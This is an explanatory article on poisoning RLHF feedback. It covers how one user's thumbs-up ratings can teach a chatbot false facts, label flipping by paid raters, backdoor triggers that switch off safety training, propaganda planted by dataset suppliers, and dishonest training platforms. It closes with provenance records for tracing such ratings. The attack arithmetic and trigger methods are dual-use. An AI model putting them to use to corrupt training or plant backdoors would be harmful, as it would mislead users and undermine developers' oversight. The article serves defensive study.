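# Poisoned user feedback in RLHF and the use of provenance records to trace it

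## How user ratings become training signals

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate or rank as better. The model first learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing, but that training alone does not teach it which of two fluent answers a person would prefer. Developers then collect judgements of the model's answers, train on them, release the updated model and collect judgements of its new answers. These judgements come from both paid staff and people who use the product.

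Users therefore have some influence over how the next version of the model answers other users. A thumbs-up given to a false answer by mistake adds a little noise, but one given on purpose, so that a later model will repeat the falsehood, is a *poisoned rating*. Planting such items in training data is called *data poisoning*. An organisation that wants to find these ratings later needs *provenance records*, metadata showing where a rating, dataset or model came from, what was done to it, and which person or system did it.

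### Who rates, and what they control

A rating consists of a prompt, one or more answers from the model, and a person's judgement of those answers. How much someone can influence training through a rating depends on which of these parts they control.

Paid raters have the most control over what goes into the training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta runs this process for the AI characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's annotators read a conversation or held one themselves, then ranked two answers, answered set questions about quality, or rewrote a poor answer, which put their own words into the training data. Training relied mainly on the annotators' preferences because Nie and colleagues found that signals from users stay noisy even after extensive filtering.

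An ordinary chatbot user can choose the prompt and rate the answer thumbs up or thumbs down, but cannot write the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) calls someone with only this access an unprivileged attacker and shows experimentally that they can still teach a model a false claim.

Other signals are collected without a rating button. The code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains on these acceptances and rejections. Meta logged whether a user replied to a character within ten minutes. The open-source project RLinf built a loop like Cursor's, described in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, that counts ten seconds without a Tab press as a rejection, even if the programmer has only stopped to think. With implicit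 signals, the user controls the surrounding code or conversation and the decision to accept, but may not know that the decision is used as a rating.

### From the click to the batch

At first, a click is only recorded in a log, along with the conversation around it. A popular product's log is far too large to train on, so developers reduce it. Nie and colleagues describe three steps that a team at Meta used. The team first removed conversations that failed privacy and safety checks. It then converted each prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), grouped prompts with similar embeddings, and dropped near-duplicates. Finally, it adjusted the mix so that openings of conversations made up at least 10% of the sample and no single character supplied more than 3%. The published limits don't include a cap on how much one user may supply, which would restrict a person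 who submits many poisoned ratings.

Sampling can also make a rare signal common in training data. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The team assembled a million training examples in which loved answers made up 10%, about a hundred times their share of ordinary traffic. Users seldom give this reaction to refusals, even justified ones, and the team's attempt to filter out the data that carried this bias helped only marginally. They left adversarial examples in and relied on a separate safety score to offset them.

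What comes out is a *batch*, the frozen and versioned set of ratings that one training run uses.

### From the batch to the model's weights

Many developers put a second model between the ratings and the chat model. This *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that predicts how highly people would rate the answer. It usually learns from pairs: for the same prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The standard formula goes back to a paper that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

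$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one scores two points higher, its chance is about 88%. Training minimises $-\log P$ over all the pairs. Each comparison therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, most strongly when the reward model had predicted the opposite choice.

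A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer without comparing it to another. For such signals, both Meta teams trained classifiers to estimate the probability that an answer will get a thumbs-up or a Love reaction.

The chat model itself does not change until the reinforcement learning stage. In that stage, as OpenAI outlines in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One rating therefore affects an answer's probability only through the scores, but it can influence many answers because the reward model also scores answers that no person has seen.

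Newly added ratings measurably change those scores. Nie and colleagues report that before Meta's batch of December 29, 2024 entered training, the newest reward model agreed with annotators on 54.6% of the batch's comparisons from live chats, little better than chance. The next reward model, whose training included the batch, agreed on 66.9%.

Developers generally combine several reward signals and give each a weight. Han and colleagues held helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and set the weight of the Love score at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then tested each of the three models on at least a million prompts from real users. The model with the 0.1 weight received 9.7% more Love reactions than the one with none, and the model with 0.3 received 28% more, with a larger drop in helpfulness. This training produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when pushed too far. Training on a reaction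 that users gave to one message in a thousand changed the tone of the answers for everyone using those versions.

Two widely used methods do without the reward model and train the chat model on ratings directly. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from pairs of answers, and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single thumbs. Both compare the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this round of training:

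$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This quantity is positive if training has made the answer $y$ more likely than it was. Hillel and colleagues write the two losses, the quantities that training drives down, as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)\,]\big)\Big]$$

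The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. In DPO, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other answer. In KTO, $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted from the reference on that prompt overall. The constant $\beta$ sets how soon the training signal weakens as the model moves away from the reference.

In DPO, a rating raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls further. In KTO, a thumbs-up raises the probability of the rated answer, and a thumbs-down lowers it. The effect is strongest when $r_\theta$ is close to $z_0$, as it is at the start of training, when both are zero. One user's click is a complete training example for KTO because the method needs no second answer for comparison.

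Cursor's method also has no separate reward model. In a simplified example that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns the model 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so showing it pays only if $p$ exceeds a quarter. Each acceptance makes that suggestion more probable in similar code, and each rejection makes it less so. The reward that Cursor uses in practice also takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things.

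Ratings can influence training without being used as a reward. For its characters, Meta used predictions of a thumbs-up or a reply only to help select training data. Models wrote several answers to each prompt, and the next model was trained to imitate the selected ones.

### Release and the next round

Developers also use ratings to test models before release. OpenAI says it gives a promising candidate to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. Han and colleagues found that, across ten model versions, the average predicted Love score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. They propose using the score, along with other checks, to decide which versions can be released. A false rating could therefore affect which model is chosen as well as how it is trained.

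Once the new model is released, users rate its answers and the *feedback loop* repeats. Developers have good reason to keep each cycle short, because these methods work best on data from the current model. Nie and colleagues trained one version on prompts from the latest model's traffic and another on prompts from older traffic, and the version trained on newer prompts produced 10.6% more engagement among active users. Shorter cycles also leave developers less time to inspect ratings before training on them.

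### Which products learn from their users

Cursor has published the fastest schedule. In September 2025, its Tab model handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and gather the data for the next step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports the same approach for Composer, a model for longer coding tasks. Cursor could release an improved Composer as often as every five hours, after automated tests. Cursor does not train on data from users who switch on Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Privacy Mode is on by default for enterprise teams.

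Jain calls this unusual and writes that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers, with a named release every few months. Meta's pace with its characters was similar, with eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025. Another coding product, GitHub's Copilot assistant, has since begun to draw on its users. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from April 24, 2026 it would train on data from individual Copilot users unless they opted out. GitHub says the data include thumbs ratings and suggestions that the user accepted or modified, and that business and enterprise plans are excluded.

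There is firm evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT on user ratings, but little evidence about the details. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* stated in April 2025 that the company teaches its models with signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. That month's update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days, had added another reward signal based on these ratings. By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Its current policy, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, allows it to train on the whole conversation in which a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. The March 13, 2026 version of the policy did not contain that provision. By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data.

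Anthropic reserves the right to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and stores the conversation for up to five years, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google uses feedback on its Gemini assistant, along with up to 24 hours of preceding chats, to improve its machine-learning technologies, even if users have turned off the setting that saves their activity.

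Such policies allow companies to train on user ratings. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies do not state how many ratings are used in training, how heavily they are weighted against other signals, or how long it takes for a model to learn from a rating. An outsider therefore cannot work out from these policies how much a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down affects ChatGPT or Claude.

### The path of one false rating

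Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong opening year for a museum, and a user who wants the error to spread presses thumbs-up. That click introduces the false signal. The developer then processes the rating as usual and could make a record at each step.

| Step | What happens to the false rating | What the developer could record |
|---|---|---|
| Click | It enters the log beside honest ratings | Account, time, prompt, answer, judgement, model version |
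| Filtering and sampling | It drops out, stays in, or gains weight | The rules in force and the weight the rating received |
| Batch | It becomes part of a frozen set | The batch's version and a list of its ratings |
| Training | It makes the wrong year score higher or become more probable | The batch, the starting model, the settings, the resulting checkpoint |
| Release | Other users get the wrong year, and some may rate it as good in turn | Which checkpoint answered which users, and when |

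Together, these records give the model's *lineage*, the chain connecting ratings to batches, training runs and models. An investigator can follow it forwards from a suspicious rating to every model that learned from it, or backwards from a false answer to the ratings that may have caused it. The names of Meta's reward models record part of this lineage. RM_241018, for instance, was trained on all data up to and including the batch of October 18, 2024, but its name doesn't identify the individual ratings in those batches.

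Privacy measures can prevent investigators from tracing feedback to the user who gave it. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it and, for commercial products, from the customer's ID too. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. An investigator with only this data might trace the museum's wrong opening year to a batch, and even to particular conversations, but be unable to tell whether fifty ratings came from fifty people or from one.

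## How one user's ratings can teach a model a false answer

The user in the museum example rewarded a mistake the chatbot had already made. An attacker may want to plant a falsehood that the model would almost never produce by itself. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research tested whether an ordinary user can do this with only prompts and ratings. In one experiment, 200 poisoned ratings made a small model prefer an invented fact to the truth on up to 65% of test questions. When the model had to write its own answers, the attack needed thousands of ratings and succeeded at most 16% of the time.

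The two results come from different versions of the study, the first of which appeared in July 2025. The researchers later revised it, gave it a new subtitle and presented it at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Bhagwat, one of the two lead researchers, lists it as a workshop poster. The revision added tests with DPO and with freely written answers, and the results of these tests were much weaker than the 2025 results.

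The study challenges three common reasons for thinking that user ratings are safe to train on. The first is that one user's votes should be outweighed by everyone else's. The second is that preference tuning seemed to change a model's tone, style and safety habits but not its factual knowledge. The third is that people using a chat window can rate the model's sentences but can't write them.

### What the attacker controls

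The unprivileged attacker in Hilel and colleagues' study can only write prompts and rate answers thumbs up or thumbs down, so the attacker can influence the answers being rated only through the prompts. Most earlier research on poisoned preference data also let the attacker write the answers, which fits a dishonest paid rater or someone who has broken into the dataset better than a customer.

The attacker wants the retrained model to give the false answer when another user, who never sees the attacker's prompts, asks an ordinary question. The attacker doesn't need to know how the provider trains its models, but the attack only works if the provider trains on the ratings.

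### Why the false answer spreads

According to Hilel and colleagues, the attacker's prompt should meet three conditions for a poisoned rating to be effective. It should resemble the question other users will ask, so that what the model learns from one carries over to the other. It should lead the model to give the false answer fairly often, because the attacker can't reward an answer that never appears. But it shouldn't do so every time.

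The attacker sets up a prompt that leaves the model to pick more or less at random between a true answer and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when the false answer comes out and can give a thumbs-down when the true one does. The choice needs to be close to random because training on a thumbs-up raises the probability of the rated answer. If the attacker simply had the model repeat the false sentence, that answer might already have a probability of 99%, and a thumbs-up could barely raise it.

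A simple calculation shows how much the balance matters. Suppose the model can give only two answers to the attacker's prompt, the false one with probability $p$ and the true one with probability $1-p$. Let $s$ be a single number that measures how strongly the model leans towards the false answer, so that $p = \sigma(s)$, with the same function $\sigma$ that turns reward scores into probabilities. A thumbs-up on the false answer trains the model to increase $\log p$. The slope of $\log p$ determines how hard that rating pushes:

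$$\frac{d}{ds}\log p = 1-p$$

In KTO, the first training step multiplies this slope by $\beta/4$ for every prompt, which leaves the comparison between prompts unchanged. The attacker gets to reward the false answer only when it appears, which happens with probability $p$. The average push per attempt is therefore

$$p \times (1-p).$$

| Chance of the false answer, $p$ | Push from one thumbs-up, $1-p$ | Average push per attempt, $p(1-p)$ |
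|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

A prompt that produces the falsehood half the time shifts the model about 25 times as much per attempt as one that produces it 99% of the time. With $p = 0.01$, each thumbs-up would shift the model a lot, but the attacker would need about a hundred attempts to get one false answer to reward.

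A thumbs-down on the true answer works the same way. The true answer appears with probability $1-p$, and a thumbs-down on it pushes the model towards the false answer by $p$, so the average push is again $p(1-p)$. If both kinds of rating have equal weight, an attacker who uses both doubles the average push at every value of $p$, and the push is still largest when the two answers are equally likely.

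The split doesn't have to be exactly even. On their poster, Hilel and colleagues report how often three models gave the false answer when given such a prompt: 68% of the time for Zephyr-7B, 46.67% for Qwen 2.5 and 43% for GPT-5. Putting these rates into the formula gives 0.218, 0.249 and 0.245, all close to the maximum of 0.25. For Qwen and GPT-5, the researchers report only this first step, not what either model would answer after training on the ratings.

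The calculation so far covers only the attacker's own prompt. The effect reaches other users because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Training that makes a sentence about the Federal Reserve more probable after one prompt also changes its probability after other prompts on the same subject. To strengthen this effect, Hilel and colleagues tested a variant in which the attacker's prompt also contained the ordinary question that later users would ask.

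### Results when the model chooses between two answers

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. The researchers invented two entities, Wag and Drizzle, and tried to teach the model false statements about them. One false statement was that a wag is an animal from the African jungle. The competing answer described a real dog-walking app called Wag.

Each training set had 2,000 examples. The researchers took 1,800 from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, to stand in for honest users' feedback. The other 200 were poisoned. The researchers then trained the model on the whole set once, using KTO and LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

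The researchers tested the result with questions about the entity, each paired with a true and a false statement. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the model assigned the false statement a higher probability than the true one.

| What the attacker could do | Questions on which the model preferred the false statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing (model before training) | About 5% |
| Choose prompts and ratings | 51% |
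| Choose prompts and ratings, with the ordinary question added to the prompt | 65% |
| Write the training examples directly | 97% |

The July 2025 text gives the baseline as 0.05% in one place and 5% in another. The 0.05% is probably an error, since 5% written as a proportion is 0.05.

The 97% result suggests that preference tuning can change more than style. With 200 positive examples, the model came to assign higher probability to statements about a made-up animal than to the true alternatives. A user who couldn't write the examples still achieved about two-thirds of that increase. Adding the ordinary question to the prompt raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, which is consistent with the idea that similarity between prompts helps the falsehood spread.

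The model may have succeeded partly because it recognized sentences from training. Hilel and colleagues write that they split their questions and answers into training and test sets, but an example test item in their appendix comes from a file whose name labels it for both training and evaluation. If the test reused sentences rewarded in training, the scores would overstate how well the model applied the false idea to new wording.

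The researchers next tried four false news stories about well-known subjects: that Apple had cancelled production of the iPhone 17, that the S&P 500 had fallen 9% in a day, that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates by 1.5 percentage points in an emergency meeting, and that US unemployment had jumped to 10.4%. They varied the number of poisoned ratings from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 0 to 10,000. For each combination, they trained the model 60 times on each story to average out chance differences between runs.

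With 250 to 1,000 poisoned ratings, the model generally preferred the false story on 75% to 87% of the questions. These numbers need a comparison with the model's behaviour before the attack, because it already preferred the false story 34% of the time when the researchers added no poisoned ratings. They blame the weakness of a seven-billion-parameter model, which tends to make things up. The starting point also varied with the number of ordinary ratings:

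| Ordinary ratings | No poisoned ratings | 1,000 poisoned ratings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% | 58 points |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 41 points |

Hilel and colleagues conclude that ordinary ratings do little to protect the model. Their figures do show a large effect even after dilution, but ordinary ratings gave some protection, since five times as many of them reduced the increase by about three-tenths. The revised paper gives the 73% figure for a ratio of one poisoned rating to 100 ordinary ones, while the July 2025 text gives it for 1,000 poisoned and 10,000 ordinary ratings, a ratio of one to ten. The discrepancy matters because the result would be far more alarming at one to 100.

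The method also worked on computer code. The researchers rewarded code that connects to a financial service without checking the server's security certificate, a flaw that lets someone intercept or alter the traffic, and gave the secure version a thumbs-down. After this training, the model preferred the insecure code in 53% of tests, compared with 0% to 3% before. The experiment used more poisoned ratings than the one with the invented animal: 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples, or 40%. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to shift a model's behaviour, but the code experiment does not show this.

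None of the attacks noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers measured these with TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a widely used exam that covers the humanities, sciences and social sciences. Zephyr scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the attack that used direct access to the data. In the other experiments on false facts, it scored around 60% however many poisoned ratings the training set contained. A developer who checked a new model only with a general exam like this would see nothing unusual.

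### Results when the model writes the answer

People usually ask a chatbot open questions, and the model writes whatever it assigns the highest probability. An attack can succeed when the model is tested on choosing between two prepared statements, which users rarely ask it to do, and still fail when the model is tested with an open question.

Suppose that, before the attack, an ordinary question about wags produces the false sentence once in a million answers and a particular true sentence once in a thousand. Training then raises the false sentence's rate to once in 500. The attack now passes the two-way test because the false sentence is twice as probable as the true one. But someone who asks the question will see the false sentence in only one answer out of 500. The other 499 may be true, evasive or wrong in some other way.

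The revised study and the poster both report that poisoning succeeded far less often on open questions than on two-way choices. In the study, training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples failed to instill false facts when Zephyr had to write its answers. False facts appeared in 16% of answers when the researchers used 10,000 examples and poisoned 5,000 of them, 25 times the number of poisoned ratings in the experiment that scored 65%. For large training sets, the poster reports 11% for the invented entity and 8% for the false news, compared with 65% and 86.7% on the two-way tests.

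An attack that works 16% of the time could still do harm. If the false answer concerned a medicine or a company, about one in six people who asked would receive it. One person could easily submit 200 ratings by hand, but 5,000 would take a sustained effort or some automation, either of which could make the account easier to notice.

The results with DPO are weaker again. The false answer won 11% of the two-way choices and appeared in 5% of the written answers. In the abstract for ICLR, Hilel and colleagues conclude that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, so the vulnerability does not depend on one training method. They call the DPO results comparable to those with KTO, which fits the written answers better than the two-way choices, where KTO reached 51% and 65%. Before any attack, Zephyr already preferred the false statements about the invented entities on about 5% of questions.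 The DPO figures therefore offer only slight support for the broader conclusion.

DPO also fits this attacker less well because it learns from pairs of answers, and a single thumbs-up rates only one. To get a pair, the product has to show two answers side by side or the developer has to pair up answers afterwards.

Another group found a similar gap between preferring an answer and writing it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 10% of the DPO training pairs were poisoned to make models criticise AI whenever the subject came up, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. The attacker could write the answers directly, which ordinary users cannot do, but the attack still succeeded only 30% of the time on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and 7% of the time on the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The models had learned to favour the poisoned answers in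 the training pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts.

The paper's suggested explanation is that DPO trains only the gap between the two answers, so a model can learn the preference without ever making the preferred answer probable enough to write. KTO rewards the rated answer more directly, which may be why it gave Hilel and colleagues stronger results, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

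### What the experiments imply for deployed chatbots

Parts of the attack clearly carry over to commercial products. A user could get a deployed model to write a chosen falsehood about as often as the attack requires; GPT-5 did so 43% of the time. Several companies reserve the right to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is not known whether training on a batch of such ratings would make a large company's model give false answers to other users.

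The experiments contained no honest ratings on the subject under attack. The UltraFeedback examples concerned unrelated topics, and Hilel and colleagues chose that dataset because Zephyr had already trained on it and they wanted the ordinary data to leave the model's existing behaviour unchanged. The ordinary ratings could therefore dilute the poisoned ones but had little chance to contradict them. On a real service, thousands of people might ask about the Federal Reserve in the same month, and some would give a thumbs-down to a false report of an emergency rate rise. Few people would ask about a small museum's opening year, so obscure facts are probably easier targets than famous ones, although the study did not test this.

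Poisoned ratings also made up a high proportion of the training set: 10% in the main experiment, 40% in the code experiment and half in the most successful test with open questions. The training set that Meta's researchers built from Love reactions had a million examples, so an attacker would need 100,000 ratings to make up 10% of it. Two hundred ratings would make up 0.02%. Hilel and colleagues argue on their poster that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned ratings, and that adding ordinary ones does not weaken the effect. However, their tests with false news stop at 10,000 ordinary ratings, and the protection seen at that point could grow with a larger set.

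Theory also gives some reason for doubt. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a fixed dataset may need many of them to mislead RLHF.

An attacker would face a further obstacle if the company trained a separate reward model. KTO trains the chat model directly on the recorded answer, so the false sentence goes into training even if the model would never write it in response to an ordinary question. With a separate reward model, the chat model learns from a poisoned rating only if it writes the false answer itself during reinforcement learning.

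If the model gives the false answer to an ordinary question once in a million attempts, then $p(1-p)$ in the earlier calculation is also about one in a million, and even a very high score would have almost no effect. The attack would have a better chance if the company also used the attacker's prompts during reinforcement learning, or if the model already made the mistake from time to time, as with the chatbot's wrong date for the museum. This suggests that planting an invented animal through a reward model would be harder than strengthening an existing error. All of this is inferred from the arithmetic, since Hilel and colleagues tested only KTO and DPO.

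The July 2025 experiments also covered a narrow range of cases, with two invented entities, four news stories and one security flaw, all tested in a single small model. The researchers list this among their limitations. A larger model might resist a false news story because it has better information, or it might learn the falsehood from fewer examples because it learns faster. The study contains no evidence either way. The ratings were also simulated. Scripts assembled the training examples from prepared files, so the experiments did not include the sampling, deduplication and weighting that a company applies to its logs.

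Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already stop the attack by privately filtering out such ratings, and that outsiders cannot check whether they do. They say they contacted major providers about the weakness.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a rebuttal as of October 2026. Computing requirements are unlikely to be the reason, since all the runs in the July 2025 version took about 265 GPU-hours in total, and each took less than an hour. A more realistic test could include honest ratings on the targeted subject, a reward model and a much smaller share of poisoned ratings.

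*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), which studies how models can learn from a stream of claims without absorbing false ones, cites *LLM Hypnosis* as evidence that a single user can inject persistent false facts. The falsehood was persistent in the sense that it outlasted the attacker's conversation and affected the model's answers to other prompts. The experiments do not show how long it would last in a product that keeps retraining, because Hilel and colleagues describe only one round of training followed by a test. In a real feedback loop, users would rate the new model's false answers, and the next round could correct the error or reinforce it.

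## Who can poison feedback and how much it takes

The attacker in Hilel and colleagues' study had one ordinary account. Other attackers have more influence over a model's training because they can open many accounts, label comparisons for pay, write the answers in a dataset, or run the training itself. In the main experiments on such attackers, researchers changed a model's behaviour by poisoning between 0.5% and 5% of its preference data. The attackers' aims ranged from longer answers to the removal of safety training, so a low percentage in one study does not mean that every attack needs so little poisoned data.

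### Fake accounts

Someone with a hundred accounts can still only write prompts and rate answers, but can submit many more ratings without any single account standing out. Hilel and colleagues' best result on open questions took 5,000 poisoned ratings. Spread over a hundred accounts, that is 50 each, a number an enthusiastic user might also submit.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, describe other ways to get the same reach, such as using malware to submit false comparisons from other people's devices or bribing a company's hired raters. Each takes money or effort, which limits how many judgements an attacker can falsify.

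Researchers have mostly studied poisoned feedback by altering part of a finished dataset. The percentages of poisoned data they report therefore don't account for the work of getting accounts past sign-up checks, or of getting the feedback selected when companies sample their logs.

### Paid raters who reverse their judgements

A paid rater can poison feedback by choosing the worse of two answers, without changing the prompt or the answers themselves. Researchers call this flipping a label.

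An early experiment, *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), tried to make a model write longer answers, which would cost users more where providers charge by length. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons and trained a reward model on the altered data. They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the reward model's scores.

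The RankPoison method starts from comparisons in which raters had rejected the longer answer. It keeps those where a clean reward model gives the two answers similar scores, then flips the preference in the ones with the largest difference in length. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the poisoned model wrote the longer answer in 73% of comparisons with a clean one. When the flips were chosen at random from the suitable comparisons, it did so in 57%.

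RankPoison's careful selection also did less damage elsewhere, raising harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, while random flips raised them to 13.7%. But 5% of that dataset is about 16,500 labels, and RankPoison picks them from the whole collection. A single rater sees only the comparisons the company assigns, so this attack would suit a corrupt contractor or an insider better.

Wu and colleagues needed far fewer flips for a narrower goal, which was to make a reward model based on LLaMA-7B score one target answer above the others. They flipped the labels on comparisons whose losing answers most resembled the target. On a safety dataset of 30,000 comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, achieved a 100% success rate. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons barely changed.

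Wu and colleagues explain that the dataset contains many identical or similar answers, so flipping a few labels can reverse most of the evidence about one answer. The same kind of attack was much weaker on data from simulated robots. In two of the three robot tasks, it succeeded only a little over half the time even with 10% of the labels flipped.

The effect also reached the language model. Before the attack, the model chose a randomly selected target answer less than 1% of the time. After preference tuning, it chose that answer 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. These figures come from a single run with a single target.

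### Raters who also choose the prompts

Some raters write the prompts as well as judging the answers. This lets them plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the *trigger*.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether such a rater could plant a secret word that switches off a model's safety training. They used about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful. They poisoned some of these by adding the word to the prompt and marking the more harmful answer as better.

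The reward model was easy to corrupt. The researchers measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version scored the safer of two answers higher:

| Comparisons poisoned | Prompts without the secret word | Prompts with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (about 212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% (about 2,100) | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (about 4,250) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A developer who tested the reward model only on ordinary prompts would find nothing wrong with it.

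The chat model was more resistant. After PPO, LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters reliably gave harmful answers in response to the secret word only when the researchers had poisoned at least 5% of the comparisons. Without the word, their answers stayed as harmless as before. A backdoor limited to one subject, murder, needed 3%. The general backdoor also needed 3% when the researchers ran PPO over the data twice.

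Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. Their setup also favored the attacker by using the same prompts to train the reward model and the chat model. With other prompts, the secret word would never appear during the chat model's reinforcement learning.

### Suppliers who write the answers

Many developers train on preference datasets that someone else assembled. Dishonest suppliers can write the answers as well as label them, so they don't have to wait for a model to produce the sentence they want.

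In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tested this with propaganda. They had a Google language model rewrite good answers to mention one of six subjects, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They added comparisons containing these answers to two public datasets, increasing the number of comparisons by 1% in one and 4.6% in the other.

The researchers first trained FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, to imitate the preferred answers, including some of the planted ones. Then, in each of three rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it to imitate the one that a poisoned reward model scored highest.

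The attack worked for 18 of the 24 combinations of subject, attitude and dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted it as a success if the mentions the attacker wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, at least 95% of the final answers included it. The reward models scored about 72% on clean comparisons, as before, but people would soon notice a chatbot that praised Pfizer in nearly every answer.

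In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of test to 21 open models. They used DPO instead of a reward model and added a trigger, an ordinary short question at the end of the prompt. With 3% of the comparisons poisoned, the trigger increased mentions of four chosen subjects by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models were generally easier to poison in the Qwen-2.5 family but more resistant in the Yi-1.5 family.

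In a second test, Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of another dataset to make the models worse in a chosen respect when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness dropped by 21 to 58 points and truthfulness by 2 to 20, so making a model generally less truthful seems harder than making it less helpful. The test didn't measure how hard it is to plant one particular false answer.

They also measured how the effect grows with the amount of poison. For mentions of Tesla by the model Llama-3-8B, they fitted this curve, in which $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ is the poisoned share of the data:

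$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

If the logarithm is natural, which agrees with their other results, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four. The curve predicts mentions in 0.25% of answers when 1% of the data is poisoned, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. For this model and subject, it suggests that a little poison does almost nothing and that the danger rises steeply after about 3%, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little can change a model dramatically.

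### Platforms that run the training

Companies can also hand their ratings to an outside service that runs the preference tuning for them. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers a dishonest service of this kind. The service checks whether a customer's task involves a subject the attacker cares about and, if so, alters the comparisons on that subject before training the reward model.

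Such a platform doesn't need fake accounts or corrupt raters, and unlike most of the other attackers, it can see the entire dataset. The customer's own copy of the ratings would still look clean, because the platform would change the ratings after receiving them from the customer.

### Whether a separate reward model protects the chat model

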